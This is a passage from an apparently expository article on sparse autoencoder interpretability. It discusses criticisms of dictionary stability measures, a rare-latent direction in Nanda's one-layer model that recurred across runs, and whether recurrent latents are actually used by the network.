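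Brzozowski and Chung also criticize the measure, cosine similarity. If the activations have a large mean, the k-means centres share it, and their cosine similarity mostly reflects that mean. For example, the vectors (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) are perpendicular, but adding 3 to the first coordinate of each raises their cosine similarity to 9/10. The average similarity between different centres was 0.36 for Pythia and 0.30 for DINOv2, and it fell to practically zero once Brzozowski and Chung subtracted the mean. Fel and colleagues write that they standardized the activations, which would have solved the problem, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public code. The results in the table do not have this problem, because Brzozowski and Chung subtracted the mean first.

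Brzozowski and Chung tested only one class of images and one layer of a small language model, and they did not search for better settings. They also have a rival method for making SAEs more stable, Aligned Training. Still, the identical starting dictionaries follow from the design of Fel and colleagues' method, and the comparison with standard SAEs is easy to repeat. Fel and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply by early October 2026. They also tested whether dictionaries recover known classification directions and separate synthetic mixtures of concepts. The criticism of stability mostly does not apply to those tests, because they compare the dictionary with a known answer.

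Consensus procedures can introduce the same problem. Two SAEs tuned briefly from the same pooled dictionary would agree because of their shared start, which is another reason to build the dictionaries from separate runs before comparing them. Giving every run the same data in the same order, as is usual, may have a similar but milder effect.

### Real signals that the network may not use

A direction can recur across independently initialized runs without representing anything recognizable. Neel Nanda reported an early example in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* (2023), after training an SAE with 16,384 latents on the neurons of a one-layer language model. About 60% of the latents fired on fewer than one token in 10,000, and nearly all of these rare latents had almost the same encoder row. A second SAE with a different random seed learned nearly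 the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.96 between the two SAEs' average encoder rows for the rare latents.

Nanda took this as a sign that the direction was a fact about the language model and not an artifact of the SAE, but could not work out what it meant. The texts on which it was strongest had no clear pattern, and it was unrelated to the average activation or to unusually large activations. The rare latents contributed very little to the SAE's performance.

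A commenter suggested that training was switching these latents off. The L1 penalty pushes a useless latent to fire as little as possible, and it fires least when its encoder row puts almost all the data on the side where it is inactive. Every useless latent in every run would then drift towards the same direction. That direction would depend on the shape of the data as a whole, so the texts on which the latents fired would have nothing in common. The explanation also fits Nanda's finding that the rare latents gathered around a new direction when he forbade the original one. Nanda found the idea persuasive, but neither he nor the commenter tested it in the discussion.

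If the commenter is right, the direction is a well-determined solution to part of the training objective and depends on the data, but it represents no concept. A consensus procedure that matched decoder vectors would probably have discarded these latents, because their decoder vectors pointed in many different directions. One that matched encoder rows could have reported them as among the most reproducible in the dictionary.

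The component from the digital watch in the ICASSO recording was also highly reproducible, and it reflected a real signal but not brain activity. Himberg and Hyvärinen could not have identified it from its rank alone.

The corresponding question for an SAE is whether a direction affects the rest of the network. The layer in Nanda's model has 2,048 neurons but passes only 512 numbers on to the rest of the model, so three quarters of the dimensions of the neurons' activations cannot affect anything the model does. An SAE still has to reconstruct those dimensions, and a large part of its encoder and decoder vectors lay in them. A latent could therefore recur in every run and have almost no influence on the output.

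Most of the SAEs in the studies of recurrence reconstruct a layer's output, so this argument does not apply directly to them, and the evidence that the network uses their latents is indirect. Masking stable latents damaged GPT-2's predictions more than masking unstable ones, but only in random groups, which could include many latents with no effect. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that stable latents were much more likely than unstable ones to have a counterpart in an SAE trained on the next layer. This shows that the directions persist in the network, but not that the network uses them, because each layer of GPT-2 adds to the vector it receives and a direction can pass through a layer without being used.

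Li's ablation experiments measured the effects of individual latents but scored each matched pair relative to the size of the original latent's effect. A pair can therefore pass even if removing either latent barely changes the output. Researchers would also have to compare the absolute sizes of those effects to find out which recurrent latents the network uses.
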